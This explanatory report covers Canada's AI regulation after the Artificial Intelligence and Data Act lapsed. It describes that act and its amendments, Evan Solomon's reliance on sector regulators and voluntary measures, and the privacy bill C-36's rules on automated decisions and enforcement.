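# Canada's approach to AI regulation under Evan Solomon after the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed

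## What the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act proposed and why it lapsed

Canada has no general law on artificial intelligence. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which was before Parliament for two and a half years, would have put legal duties on companies that build or run AI systems with serious effects on people. It died in committee in January 2025. Evan Solomon, who became the country's first AI minister that May, chose not to bring it back, and no later bill has replaced it. In June 2026 he tabled Bill C-36, which takes up the privacy part of the package that included AIDA but leaves out the AI part. The Parliament of Canada listed the bill at second reading that August.

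François-Philippe Champagne, then minister of innovation, science and industry, introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022. The bill combined AIDA with a new privacy law for businesses and an act creating a tribunal to impose penalties under that law. An earlier version of the privacy law, Bill C-11, died when the government called the 2021 election, as the law firm DLA Piper recounts in *Canada tables Bill C-36*.

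The government argued that AIDA was needed to fill gaps in the laws that already applied to AI. In a March 2023 companion document, available in AGORA as *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, it listed existing statutes, including those on privacy, product safety, drugs, motor vehicles, banking and human rights, and noted that the health and banking regulators were already adapting to machine learning. But it argued that a person turned down by a biased system may never learn of the bias, so a human rights commission that waits for complaints cannot help. It also argued that many sensitive uses of AI fall under no sector's regulator, and that Canada lacked minimum standards that applied across sectors.

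### How the act would have worked

AIDA rested on the federal power over trade, so it covered anyone who designed, developed, released or managed an AI system in the course of international or interprovincial commerce. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-27* (2022) defined an AI system broadly as one that processes data about human activities at least partly autonomously, using machine learning or another technique, to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. The act excluded federal government institutions and products controlled by the defence minister or the two main intelligence agencies.

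Most of the duties applied only to a "high-impact system", which the 2022 text defined as any system that met criteria the cabinet would set later by regulation. According to the companion document, the government would consider factors such as the severity of possible harm, the scale of use, whether people could realistically opt out, and whether another law already dealt with the risk. It named hiring and credit screening, biometric identification, content recommendation, self-driving and medical triage as systems of interest.

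The Act would have required a company to assess whether any AI system it was responsible for was high-impact. For a high-impact system, it would have had to set up measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm or biased output, then monitor whether its people followed the measures and whether the measures worked. It would also have had to keep records of all this, including its reasons for classifying the system as it did, and publish a plain-language description of the system and the steps taken to reduce its risks. If use of the system caused or was likely to cause material harm, the company would have had to notify the minister as soon as feasible.

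"Harm" meant that an individual suffered physical or psychological injury, property damage, or economic loss. "Biased output" meant output that treated someone worse, without justification, on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits. In the companion document's example, a lender's model could consider income, even though income correlates with race and gender, because it bears on whether people repay, but the model could not use stand-ins for race or gender as signs of creditworthiness.

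The government also gave an example of how the act would divide responsibility. A university researcher who publishes a model would have no obligations, because a model alone is not a complete system and the work is not commercial. Firm A, which trains that model on its own data and sells the result as a high-impact system, would have to test it, make it safe and document its limits. Firm B, which buys and runs the system, would have to check that its own use fits those limits, monitor the system and publish a description of it.

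The minister would have enforced the Act. He could have demanded records, ordered an audit at the company's expense, required the company to fix problems the audit found, and ordered it to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Once he filed such an order with the Federal Court, it would have had the force of a court order. He would have designated an official in his own department as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner to help him, and the commissioner would have had the powers he delegated.

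The maximum fines for a company were the greater of a fixed sum and a share of its gross global revenue in the previous year:

| Offence | On indictment | On summary conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Breaching the duties above, or obstructing or misleading the minister or an auditor | $10 million or 3% | $5 million or 2% |
| Building or running AI on personal information known to be unlawfully obtained; knowingly or recklessly releasing a system that then causes serious harm; releasing one to defraud the public | $25 million or 5% | $20 million or 4% |

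Individuals who committed the more serious offences would have faced up to five years less a day in prison. A company charged with breaching its duties could have defended itself by showing due diligence. The bill also allowed lighter administrative penalties, but only after the cabinet had written separate regulations for them.

The government planned to bring the regulations into effect two years after the bill became law: six months of consultation, twelve months of drafting, three more months of consultation and a final three months before they took effect. It also intended to spend the first years on education and voluntary compliance. If Parliament had passed C-27 on the day the bill died, the duties would have applied to companies from early 2027 at the earliest.

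### The amendments of November 2023

The 2022 text was five months older than ChatGPT, and by the autumn of 2023 Champagne was proposing to rewrite much of it. He sent the House industry committee his AI amendments on 28 November 2023, by which time the committee had already held ten meetings on the bill. The letter and its annexes, from his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), usually called ISED, would have moved the definition of a high-impact system into the act itself, through a schedule of seven classes of use:

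- decisions about employment, from recruitment to dismissal
- decisions about whether to provide someone a service, at what cost and in what order of priority
- biometric processing to identify people without their consent, or to judge their behaviour or state of mind
- moderating or ranking content on search engines and social media
- health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices, which Health Canada already reviews
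- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them
- police work

Because the law exempted government, the duties for the last two classes would have fallen on the private vendors who sell such systems to courts and police forces. The cabinet could have added, changed or deleted classes by regulation, but it would first have had to consider how severe the effects were, who bore them, and whether another law already addressed them.

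The amendments would also have created a category of general-purpose systems, including large language models, that were designed for use in many fields, even ones their developers had not contemplated. Before first releasing such a system, a developer would have had to assess the effects of any reasonably foreseeable use, reduce the risks and test whether the reductions worked, build in features for human oversight, and make best efforts to ensure that the public could recognise the system's output as machine-made. A qualified third party would then have had to assess whether the developer had done these things. An operator who found that a general-purpose system had caused serious harm, or that its safeguards against serious harm were failing, would have had to shut it down until better safeguards were in place, and report to the Commissioner. AI systems of every kind would have had to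 disclose that they were AI if a person could reasonably mistake them for a human.

The Commissioner would also have taken over investigations from the minister, with the power to enter business premises, copy data and test AI systems. The minister would have kept the power to order companies to fix or withdraw a system.

Champagne wrote to the committee that "it is pivotal that we pass AIDA now" and warned that delay would leave AI systems unregulated in Canada "for many more years".

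### The objections

The most common complaint was that the bill lacked substance. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2023), in *AIDA companion document overview and questions*, described considerable unease among MPs and the public that AIDA was "nothing but a shell of a bill", and thought the companion document was marketing that left the fundamental criticisms unanswered. The law firm McMillan reported the same criticism from the debates in Parliament, and Gowling WLG, in *Proposed artificial intelligence and data act* (2023), attributed much of the uncertainty to the bill leaving both the systems covered and the measures required to later regulations. The text supports this criticism, since all seven duties in the original act left their details to regulations. A company reading the bill in 2022 could learn how large its fine might be but had no way to tell whether the act applied to it. Champagne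 told the committee that the most consistent feedback he had received was a request for more clarity.

His amendments only partly addressed this. Most companies could have used the list of classes to tell whether they were covered, but their obligations still depended largely on regulations that nobody had drafted. One speaker at the committee called the amendments "still very vague" and objected to how much power they gave ISED (openparliament.ca).

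Critics also objected to who would enforce the act. ISED exists to promote Canadian industry. According to Champagne's own annex, many stakeholders thought AIDA gave the minister too much power, and some saw a conflict of interest between policing AI companies and helping them grow. The government argued in the companion document that enforcement decisions would shape policy in such a new field, so the two functions had to be kept together in the early years. Moving investigations to the Commissioner was a real concession. But the Commissioner would have stayed inside ISED, and the minister would have taken over the job whenever the post was vacant, so the critics had reason to be unsatisfied.

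The government's own timetable best illustrates the objection that it had consulted too little. It promised a "broad and inclusive" consultation of industry, academics, civil society and communities, to begin after Royal Assent, the final step by which a bill becomes law. That consultation was to include the question of which systems should count as high-impact, so MPs would have voted on the act before the public had its say on what it covered. The feedback that Champagne credited for his amendments had all arrived after he tabled the bill. Some critics wanted more than amendments. A report by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, urged the government to consider withdrawing C-27 and proposed 19 changes. The reading list in the official record, the Parliament of Canada's *C-27*, includes an account of that report and another of civil liberties groups' concerns about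 fundamental rights.

According to DLA Piper, industry critics thought AIDA might prove more restrictive than the European Union's AI Act. The government therefore faced criticism both from people who wanted a stronger law and from people who wanted a lighter one, and greater clarity was about the only change that would have pleased both groups.

The last objection was to tying AI rules to privacy reform. An MP told the House in October 2024 that many members had asked to split the bill so that they could study two "very disparate" topics separately, and that civil society groups, academics and businesses had panned both (openparliament.ca, 2024). In *Bill C-36* (2026), the law firm Fasken judged that the pairing had slowed the whole bill. Events in committee support that view, since a privacy dispute there held up the AI act.

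### How the bill died

The House voted twice on C-27 at second reading on 24 April 2023, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, and sent the whole bill to the industry committee. The committee held its first meeting on the bill that September and began reviewing it clause by clause in April 2024. It stalled over who should penalize companies for breaking privacy law.

The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) has governed how businesses collect, use and disclose personal information since 2001. The Privacy Commissioner, an independent officer of Parliament, oversees the Act and can investigate complaints, compel evidence, enter business premises and audit a company's practices. After an investigation, however, he can only publish findings and make recommendations. He cannot fine a company or order it to change its practices. He or the complainant must go to the Federal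 Court to seek a binding order or damages.

C-27 would have let the Commissioner issue orders and recommend fines, but a new tribunal would have imposed the fines and heard appeals. The Conservatives opposed the tribunal. Their MP Rick Perkins called it "an added layer of bureaucracy" and moved to give its powers to the Commissioner, with appeals going straight to court.

On 26 September 2024, at its last meeting on the bill, the committee was still on clause 2, which contained the entire new privacy act. AIDA was clause 39. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2024), members opened the meeting with a Conservative motion about a federal clean-technology fund. They then spent less than five minutes on C-27 before Perkins moved another motion, on subsidies for electric vehicles, and the chair let the officials who had come to answer questions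 leave.

Champagne had just told reporters that the opposition had spent over a year slowing the bill down. Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party replied that the government side had been delaying too. Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal, denied that his party had filibustered but conceded, in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology*, that "we've reached an impasse" over the tribunal. Masse wanted to save the privacy work, but he doubted that the committee could get to the AI part at all, or that the Senate would have time to deal with it if they did.

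The committee turned to other business, and on 21 November it confirmed that C-27 would stay on hold until at least February 2025, according to Mondaq's *Download Bill C-27 timeline of developments* (2024). On 6 January 2025 the Governor General, on Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's advice, prorogued Parliament, which ended the session and all government bills that had not yet passed. The House can revive such bills in the next session, but it did not sit again before the spring election, so it had no chance to revive C-27. The committee had devoted 34 meetings to the bill without voting on any part of AIDA or on any of Champagne's amendments to it.

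The Liberals won the election under a new leader, Mark Carney, who in May 2025 appointed Solomon to the new post of minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation. Until then, the industry minister had been mainly responsible for AI policy, while Canadian Heritage, Justice, Public Safety and the Treasury Board handled parts of it. In *Solomon's Choice*, a column written that month, the law professor Michael Geist called the earlier legislation ill-considered and too close to the European model. He thought Solomon would have to choose between following Europe, which might drive companies to the United States, and following the United States, which would leave little recourse if AI did real harm.

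## The government's case for relying on existing regulators

In his first speech as minister, on 10 June 2025, Solomon told a conference in Ottawa that Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and concentrate on the economic benefits of AI. His regulatory work would focus on data protection and privacy. According to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation*, he argued that international constraints had failed because the United States and China did not want any, and that it would be a "waste of time" for Canada to act alone.

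Solomon did not rule out an AI law. In BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*, he said C-27 was "not gone", but that the government would have to re-examine it and would regulate in steps, starting with privacy. He was more specific on 23 June. Hemmadi (2025), in *Liberals won’t reintroduce old AI law but will address copyright issues*, reported that the government would not bring back AIDA wholesale but was considering which parts to revive, and was working on a new "regulatory framework" that would cover copyright. Solomon supported in principle creators' right to compensation when AI companies use their work, though he said the courts were still deciding what the limits were.

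By the autumn Solomon had a slogan, "light, tight, right", and in late October he told a conference in Montréal, "I will be putting down legislation." BetaKit's *Evan Solomon teases new AI laws* reports that the details he gave concerned data transfers, children's data and deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people), which are mostly matters for a privacy bill. If that is what he meant, he kept his promise in June 2026, when the government introduced the privacy bill, C-36, and the online safety bill, C-34, though neither was a successor to AIDA.

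The national strategy, AI for All, came out on 4 June 2026 with $2.3 billion in spending. Riehl (2026) noted in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending* that it gave few details on how the government would regulate the sector. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the chapter on protecting Canadians commits the government to privacy and online safety laws, work on watermarking AI-generated content, a certification programme, and money for technical standards and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, but does not propose a law on AI systems as such. Geist, in *AI for All, Details to Follow*, read the strategy as confirming that the government had no plans for AI-specific regulation. He thought it justifiable to reject a European-style act, since that model had not spread and the EU was struggling to implement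 its own.

Eleven days later, the Bloc Québécois MP Gabriel Ste-Marie asked Solomon whether he would introduce a bill like the AI part of C-27. In the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 045* (2026), Solomon replied with job targets, adoption rates and the number of action items in the strategy, without ever saying yes or no.

No bill has revived the parts of AIDA that were under consideration in 2025, including the high-impact category and its duties. The strategy's chapter on protection does not explain what the government considered or why it decided against it. The promised copyright rules have not appeared either. The strategy offers creators a $50 million programme to help them use AI "on their own terms", but it includes no new licensing requirement and, as Geist noted, no duty on AI companies to disclose the works they train on. Solomon told the committee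 that the heritage minister, Marc Miller, was dealing with copyright, that court cases were continuing, and that the principle of compensation still held. He took the same position in June 2025, but at that time he was also promising rules.

### The autumn 2025 consultation

The government consulted the public in October 2025 in what it called a 30-day sprint. Solomon appointed a task force of 28 people from industry, research and other fields, who wrote 32 reports totalling nearly 350 pages. More than 11,000 people answered an online survey of 26 questions.

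Many of those consulted seem to have wanted more regulation than they got. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, which combines the survey with the task force's advice, lists themes that include clear regulations with sector-specific standards, strong oversight, risk-based certification, enforcement, and strict liability. Voluntary measures could provide some of the certification, but not enforcement or strict liability.

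This summary is decent evidence that respondents raised these demands, but it cannot show how common they were. The department used four commercial language models to sort the survey answers. Solomon told MPs in February 2026 that this had cut eight months of work to eight days, that staff had also engaged with the answers, and that he had read the task force's reports himself. Luc Thériault, another Bloc MP, objected in the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence Number 026* (2026) that the survey had accepted anonymous answers, so nobody could be sure that people had written them. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* pointed out that readers could not tell who held a given view or how many people did. Blair Attard-Frost noted in an opinion piece for BetaKit, *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, that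 the department had taken some of the report's wording directly from the models' output.

About 160 academics, lawyers, experts and civil society groups signed a letter objecting to the consultation's short deadline, its leading questions and the absence of human rights and civil liberties representatives from the task force. The law professor Teresa Scassa writes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that they announced a boycott and later opened their own "People's Consultation." She thought the department should already have learned from the complaints about AIDA how people wanted to be heard. When Thériault asked Solomon how many of the signatories he had met, Solomon said he did not know who they were.

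In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Michael Geist (2026) compared the task force's reports with the government's summary of them and argued that the department had consistently softened what the experts wrote. Several experts had blamed slow procurement, a shortage of domestic capital and a dependence on grants for Canada's failure to turn research into companies, but the summary presented a list of balanced priorities. He thought the most important difference was on regulation. Some experts wanted rules quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment, hurt Canadian firms and target technology that Canada does not control. The government's summary presented this disagreement as a shared commitment to trust.

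Geist had used ChatGPT and Perplexity to summarise the 32 reports, so he was partly comparing one machine summary with another. But BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force* also found the advice "fractured", which supports his criticism. That criticism applies only to the experts. He said the government's summary made them look more united on trust and safety than they were, and he expected audits and risk-based regulation to be central to the strategy. Oddly, the government ended up closer to the experts whose warnings it had left out of the summary.

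### Why a mid-sized country might hold back

The case for relying on existing regulators starts with the size of Canada's market. Stevenson and da Mota point out in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It* that any company that wants to sell to 450 million Europeans or 330 million Americans has to accept their rules. Canada has about 41 million people. A foreign developer that disliked Canadian rules could delay its product there or not release it at all, while a Canadian developer would have to meet those rules as well as the rules of every market it exports to. About 85 percent of Canadian technology firms have fewer than ten employees, and they have no compliance teams. The head of Canvass AI, an industrial AI company in Toronto, told a World Trade Organization committee that complying with several jurisdictions at once was among the costliest barriers it faced.

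An AI law could also draw retaliation from the United States. The Trump administration has warned against "excessive regulation" of AI and threatened to retaliate against governments that put new requirements on American technology firms, Hemmadi reported. Canada has already yielded to such pressure once, when Carney dropped a tax on large digital companies to keep trade talks going. An AI law would heavily affect the same companies. *Finding the balance* (2026), by the Canadian law firm Osler, adds that a burdensome regime could push AI development and deployment into countries with lighter rules. It also notes that individual American states have begun to pass AI laws, so the contrast with the United States is less stark than federal policy alone suggests.

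AIDA's failure helps the government's case as well, although the dispute that finally stalled the bill was over privacy fines.

Osler's main point is that existing law already regulates many uses of AI. Quebec requires organizations to tell people when a decision about them was fully automated, and gives them a way to have a human review it. Since January 2026, Ontario has required employers to disclose that they use AI to screen job applicants. Federal and provincial road laws apply to self-driving cars, PIPEDA applies whether a person or a machine processes the data, and human rights law forbids discrimination by either. This is a fair description, but two of the best examples are provincial, so a job applicant's legal protection depends on where she lives.

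The claim about investment is the weakest part of the case. Stevenson and da Mota cite a study of nearly 3,000 venture-backed start-ups with Canadian founders, in which only a third of the high-potential companies launched in 2024 still had their headquarters in Canada. But Canada had no AI law in 2024, so the cost of complying with one did not drive those companies away. Regulation also does not seem to be what keeps ordinary businesses from using AI. The strategy cites a Statistics Canada finding that 78 percent of the firms that have not adopted AI do not see how it would benefit what they sell.

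The economic gain from AI adoption is also uncertain. In June 2025 Solomon put it at up to 8 percent of GDP, while the strategy aims for 3 percent. The strategy also reports that Canada ranks 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI, and it treats low trust as one of the main obstacles to adoption. Low trust could equally be an argument for more regulation. Michael McGrath, the EU's commissioner for consumer protection, made roughly that argument at the Montréal conference where Solomon promised legislation.

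Stevenson and da Mota want Canada to coordinate the rules that other countries already have before it writes a comprehensive set of its own. Under mutual recognition, a safety assessment that a company passed in one market would count in another. Countries could also agree on common documentation templates and run joint "sandboxes", where a company tests a system against several rulebooks at once. Stevenson and da Mota would also keep targeted domestic rules for areas such as online harms, Indigenous data rights, banking, telecommunications and the government's own use of AI.

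Coordinating with other countries is a better idea than writing a second AIDA in isolation, but mutual recognition only works if both sides require assessments. If Canada requires none for AI systems, a European certificate has no Canadian rule to satisfy, and Canadian firms have no domestic assessment to offer abroad. Coordination would probably work best with a minimal Canadian law that companies could meet using their European or Korean paperwork. The strategy does fund the Standards Council of Canada, partly so that testing and certification are accepted across borders. But when Ste-Marie asked why its plans for Europe covered markets and suppliers and not regulatory harmonization, Solomon talked about a technology alliance with Germany and the merger of Cohere, Canada's main developer of large language models, with the German firm Aleph Alpha.

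Osler proposes enforcing existing laws, filling real gaps with narrow measures and letting sector regulators lead, much as Ottawa is doing. It also proposes a "harm-based backstop law", which the government has not. That law could ban some uses of AI outright and let the government impose safeguards by regulation as new harms appeared.

### Three sectors where rules already apply

Solomon's favourite example comes from medicine. When a reporter asked him on 10 November 2026 whether Canada had enough safeguards, he answered that "you can't develop an AI medical device and just release it" (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*).

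Health Canada already regulates medical products that use AI under the Medical Devices Regulations, which are binding. The regulations sort devices into four classes by risk, and manufacturers need a licence to sell any device above the lowest class. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, so an AI stethoscope that screens children for heart murmurs, an example Solomon often uses, should qualify. Health Canada's 2025 guidance on machine learning explains what evidence the department expects about training data, testing and monitoring after sale. It also lets manufacturers seek advance approval for planned changes to a model, which matters because developers keep updating their models.

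The medical device regulations do not cover software that schedules patients or handles a hospital's paperwork, and they are poorly suited to general chatbots that people ask about their symptoms. They also leave it largely to the provinces and the medical profession to govern how doctors use a device. The example is even weaker as an argument against AIDA, because Champagne's amendments would have left medical devices to Health Canada anyway.

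The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises banks. Its Guideline E-23 covers model risk, which is the risk that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. OSFI published the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The version it replaces, from 2017, applies only to deposit-taking institutions, while the new one also applies to insurers and explicitly covers AI. An institution will have to keep an inventory of its models, including those it buys from outside, rate each one by risk, have someone independent of the developers review it, and monitor it until it is retired. The guideline is not a statute, but OSFI supervises these institutions closely, so a bank would be unwise to ignore it.

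E-23 does not apply to provincially regulated credit unions or to most lenders that are not banks. Its purpose is also narrower than AIDA's, since OSFI's concern is whether a bank's models endanger the bank. OSFI may see a model that wrongly turns down creditworthy applicants as a flaw in the bank's controls, but the guideline gives the applicants no right to an explanation or an appeal.

The third case is the federal government itself, which AIDA would have exempted. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has been in force since 2019 and binds most federal departments when they use software to make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone gets a benefit or a permit. Before using a system, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels, and publish the result. The duties increase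 with the level and include notifying the people affected, testing for bias, explaining the decision, providing a way to challenge it and, at the two highest levels, having a human make the final decision. Of the three instruments, the directive is the closest to what AIDA would have required of companies.

The directive does not cover the private sector, and it exempts national security systems. It also applies only when software helps to decide something about a person. Michael Barrett, a Conservative MP, complained to Solomon that the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot had cost $18 million and given wrong answers 66 percent of the time. The directive probably does not apply to a bot that only answers general tax questions, even when its answers are wrong. Solomon points to a public register of about 413 federal uses of AI, which makes such systems easier to find. But the Treasury Board is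 part of the same government as the departments it polices, and no outside regulator can fine a department that ignores the directive.

All three work because an authority already had power over the user: it could refuse a licence, supervise a bank or instruct a department. In most provinces, no authority has similar power over a private employer that screens applicants with software. The government itself pointed to this gap in 2023 when it argued for AIDA. Solomon now relies mainly on the privacy bill to cover automated decisions of this kind. In November he conceded to the reporter that the most advanced models were "a real concern". He pointed to safety research and international cooperation to address them, since no sector regulator is responsible for these models.

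### Voluntary measures

Outside those sectors, the government has mostly asked companies to make commitments. Champagne began this in September 2023 with a voluntary code for developers and managers of advanced generative AI, which he meant as a stopgap until AIDA took effect. Companies that signed agreed, among other things, to assess risks, test their systems and be open about their limits. A company that signs and then falls short faces no penalty beyond damage to its reputation. The code remains in place even though AIDA lapsed. Mark Schaan, the associate deputy minister, told MPs in February 2026 that it was "extraordinarily helpful" as a way for companies to reassure the market. Solomon cited it in June when Ste-Marie asked why the strategy did not discuss the ethics of generative AI.

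The next measure is the Canada Trusted AI Certification programme, which the strategy announces in one sentence as a way to help people identify trustworthy products. Geist describes it as voluntary. The announcement does not specify who would certify products, what standard they would use, or what would happen if a certified product turned out to be unsafe. A voluntary programme can work if buyers insist on certification, and the federal government, which wants to be a major customer for Canadian AI, could do so. If buyers do not insist, the companies with the most to hide can decline to apply.

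The most recent example concerns data centres. In June 2026 the Conservative MP Michael Guglielmin cited a poll in which 68 percent of Canadians opposed a large data centre near their home, and asked Solomon whether he would make operators disclose their energy and water use. Solomon replied that the provinces allocate power, and that the federal government sets criteria for the projects it supports. On 3 September he announced national principles. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada launches Canada’s Responsible Data Centre Development Principles* (2026) lists five: data centres must not shift electricity costs to Canadians, and they must create lasting local benefits, minimize water use and environmental harm, be transparent about local impacts, and bring strategic value to Canada. The 23 signatories include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI,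 Anthropic, Cohere, Bell and Telus.

Although the framework repeatedly uses the word "must", CTV News' *Why federal guidelines for AI data centres are facing pushback* reported that it has no legal force. The article quoted a critic, Dru Jay, who expected "no consequences at all from the federal government" for companies that broke their commitments. Provincial control over electricity partly explains the lack of legal force, but it does not obviously explain why disclosure should be optional. Any consequences are more likely to come from local governments. The department wants communities to use the principles as a baseline when they consider major projects, and a town council deciding whether to approve a data centre has leverage that Ottawa has chosen not to use.

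## The privacy and online safety bills that would bind AI companies

The national strategy relies on two bills for most of its legal protection. Marc Miller introduced the online safety bill, C-34, on 10 June 2026, and Solomon introduced the privacy bill, C-36, five days later. C-36 would bind AI companies that handle personal information, and C-34 would bind those that run chatbots the public uses. Neither bill regulates AI systems as such, so a company that does neither of these things, such as one selling software that finds cracks in pipelines, would have no duties under either.

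### Personal information and AI training

Bill C-36 would replace the privacy part of PIPEDA with the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. The bill defines personal information to include anything an organization infers about an identifiable person. If a retailer uses a model to infer from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant, that inference would be her personal information. She could ask to see it, have it corrected if she showed it was wrong, and in some cases have it deleted. According to Fasken, MPs had added the wording on inferences to C-27 before that bill died.

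Consent remains the default. An organization would have to explain in plain language what information it wants, why, how it will use that information, what consequences are foreseeable and who else may receive it. It could not refuse service to people who withhold consent to anything the service does not need.

AI developers will care more about the exceptions, none of which mentions AI training. Fasken reads them as partly meant to help with training on publicly accessible information, but a developer would have to fit its work into one of these general provisions:

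- **Publicly available information.** The exception covers only the kinds of information that the cabinet lists by regulation, so a post would not qualify just because anyone can read it.
- **Internal research and development.** A company could use information without consent if it first de-identified it, which means altering it so that it no longer directly identifies anyone. This exception covers use but not collection. It would help a retailer train a model on its own sales records, but not a developer that wants to scrape forums.
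- **Legitimate interest.** A company could collect, use or disclose information if its interest outweighed the foreseeable harm to the person, a reasonable person would expect the activity, and the purpose was not to influence that person's behaviour or decisions. It would first have to carry out a privacy impact assessment, which the Commission could demand to see.

Legitimate interest looks like the most plausible legal basis for scraping the web, but the hard part would be showing what people expect. Someone who wrote on a parenting forum in 2012 probably did not expect a company to train a language model on the post, while someone writing today might. The regulator and the courts would have to decide which expectation counts. With or without consent, the developer's purpose would also have to be one that a reasonable person considers appropriate.

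A developer could also anonymize the data, and the law would then no longer apply to it. C-27 originally required that nobody could be identified from anonymized data by any means. C-36 requires only that there be no reasonably foreseeable risk of identification, a standard that Fasken traces to Quebec's privacy law, Law 25. Anonymization must still be irreversible, which is hard to achieve with free text full of names and life stories. C-36 also resembles Law 25 in requiring a privacy impact assessment before a company sends personal information abroad. Many Canadian businesses that use American AI services would have to do one.

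The right to deletion would cover information that an organization handled unlawfully, that the person has withdrawn consent for, or that a service no longer needs. A company could not refuse in the unlawful cases. In the others it could refuse on any of six grounds. One that could matter a great deal for AI applies when deletion would harm the company unduly, and by more than keeping the information would harm the person. A developer asked to remove someone's posts from a trained model could argue that retraining costs too much, although it would have to report the refusal and its reasons to the Commission. Solomon told reporters that people could have deepfakes deleted too, according to CFJC Today's *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion* (2026). A request to a company that holds a deepfake should succeed, but the bill exempts individuals who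 use information only for personal purposes.

The bill treats the information of anyone under 18 as sensitive, which calls for stronger safeguards and makes it harder to rely on implied consent. A company could not refuse to delete a child's information on the grounds that deleting it would make a service less accurate.

The government has promised more on surveillance pricing, which means using a customer's data to set the price she sees, than the bill delivers. A backgrounder from the Government of Canada (2026) lists "inappropriate surveillance pricing" as a target, but the phrase does not appear in the bill. Solomon said only that the bill would give the government a path towards addressing it. Gowling WLG argues that companies would need express consent for personalized pricing, because the main exceptions exclude any use meant to influence a person's decisions. That reading is sensible,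 but a seller could reply that it sets prices to earn more from people who have already decided to buy. The bill lets the minister ask the Commission for guidance, which will probably settle the question.

### One refused loan

C-36's rules on automated decision-making are the part of the bill closest to AIDA. They cover any technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment, from a simple scoring formula to a neural network, when it makes a prediction, recommendation or decision that could have a "legal or similarly significant effect" on someone. The bill does not define that phrase, which replaces C-27's "significant impact". Fasken notes that the new wording follows the European Union's privacy regulation, whose preamble gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically.

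Suppose a woman applies through her bank's app for a $20,000 car loan, and a model rejects her application within seconds. Under the bill, the bank must already have published a general explanation of how it uses such models, but the refusal does not have to mention that one was used. She may have to look for that explanation or guess that a model was involved.

If the applicant asks in writing, the bank has 30 days to explain, and can extend that by up to 30 more. It must tell her in plain language what types of personal information the model used, where they came from, and the main reasons for the result. For example, the bank might say that the model used her income from the application and her repayment history from a credit bureau, and that her high card balances counted most against her. That is more than she would get under the banking regulator's Guideline E-23. If the credit bureau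 had mixed her up with someone else, she would know to check its records.

She can also ask for the information itself, including anything the model inferred about her, such as her predicted chance of losing her job. The bank may withhold information if releasing it would reveal commercial secrets. That exception applies to access to information and does not mention explanations, so she should get the reasons even if the bank withholds the score.

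She may then write to an employee who is "able to review" the decision. The wording does not expressly require the employee to reconsider the loan, reply to her or have the authority to overturn the model's decision, so it is weaker than the "right to human review" that law firms call it. A bank could have someone read her letter and file it, then argue that it had complied.

Quebec's law also offers human review, but its duty to disclose a fully automated decision applies even if no one asks, which makes it better for someone who does not suspect that software was involved. C-36 is broader in that it would also apply where a loan officer signs off on a model's recommendation, so it is better for someone whose bank keeps a human nominally in charge.

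Most job applicants rejected by software would probably get none of this. The bill expressly covers applicants only at federally regulated employers such as banks, airlines and railways. It would cover other employers only if their screening counted as a commercial activity, and hiring one's own staff usually does not. This was one of the main gaps that AIDA's employment class would have filled.

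### Complaints, orders and fines

If the bank ignores her request, the law treats its silence as a refusal, and she has six months to complain. The case would then go through these steps:

1. **Complaint.** She files it with the Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, a new official inside the Commission. The Commissioner must investigate unless one of 13 exceptions applies, for instance that the company has already given a fair response. The Commissioner can also open a case without a complaint, compel evidence and enter business premises.
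2. **Notice of contravention.** If the Commissioner has reasonable grounds to believe that the bank broke the law, and the parties have not settled, the bank receives a notice with the facts, a proposed order and any penalty.
3. **Review by the Commission.** She or the bank normally has 30 days to ask other members of the Commission to review the notice. They decide on the balance of probabilities and can confirm, change or cancel it. If nobody asks, the notice stands.
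4. **Appeal to the Federal Court.** Either side has 30 days to appeal the Commission's decision. The court can substitute its own decision or send the case back.

She could also sue for any loss once the finding of a contravention was final. This process drops the separate tribunal that C-27 stalled over, but it still puts a layer between the Commissioner and the court, which the Conservatives had objected to.

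The Commission could not fine the bank for refusing to explain the decision, because the bill's list of provisions whose breach can lead to a penalty omits the section on explanations and human review. The Commission could order the bank to answer, but the bank would risk a fine only if it knowingly defied the order. The bank could face a penalty at once, however, for failing to publish the general account of its automated systems. The right most useful to people affected by AI is therefore the slowest to enforce, perhaps because the drafters wanted to spare companies from penalties over individual requests.

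For the listed breaches, the Commission could impose a penalty of up to $10 million or 3 percent of the previous year's gross global revenue, whichever is greater. For the most serious offences, such as knowingly hiding a data breach, unlawfully re-identifying people or defying an order, courts could impose fines of up to $25 million or 5 percent of that revenue, whichever is greater.

| Maximum | Firm with $2 million in revenue | Firm with $400 billion in revenue |
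|---|---|---|
| Penalty | $10 million (3% would be $60,000) | $12 billion |
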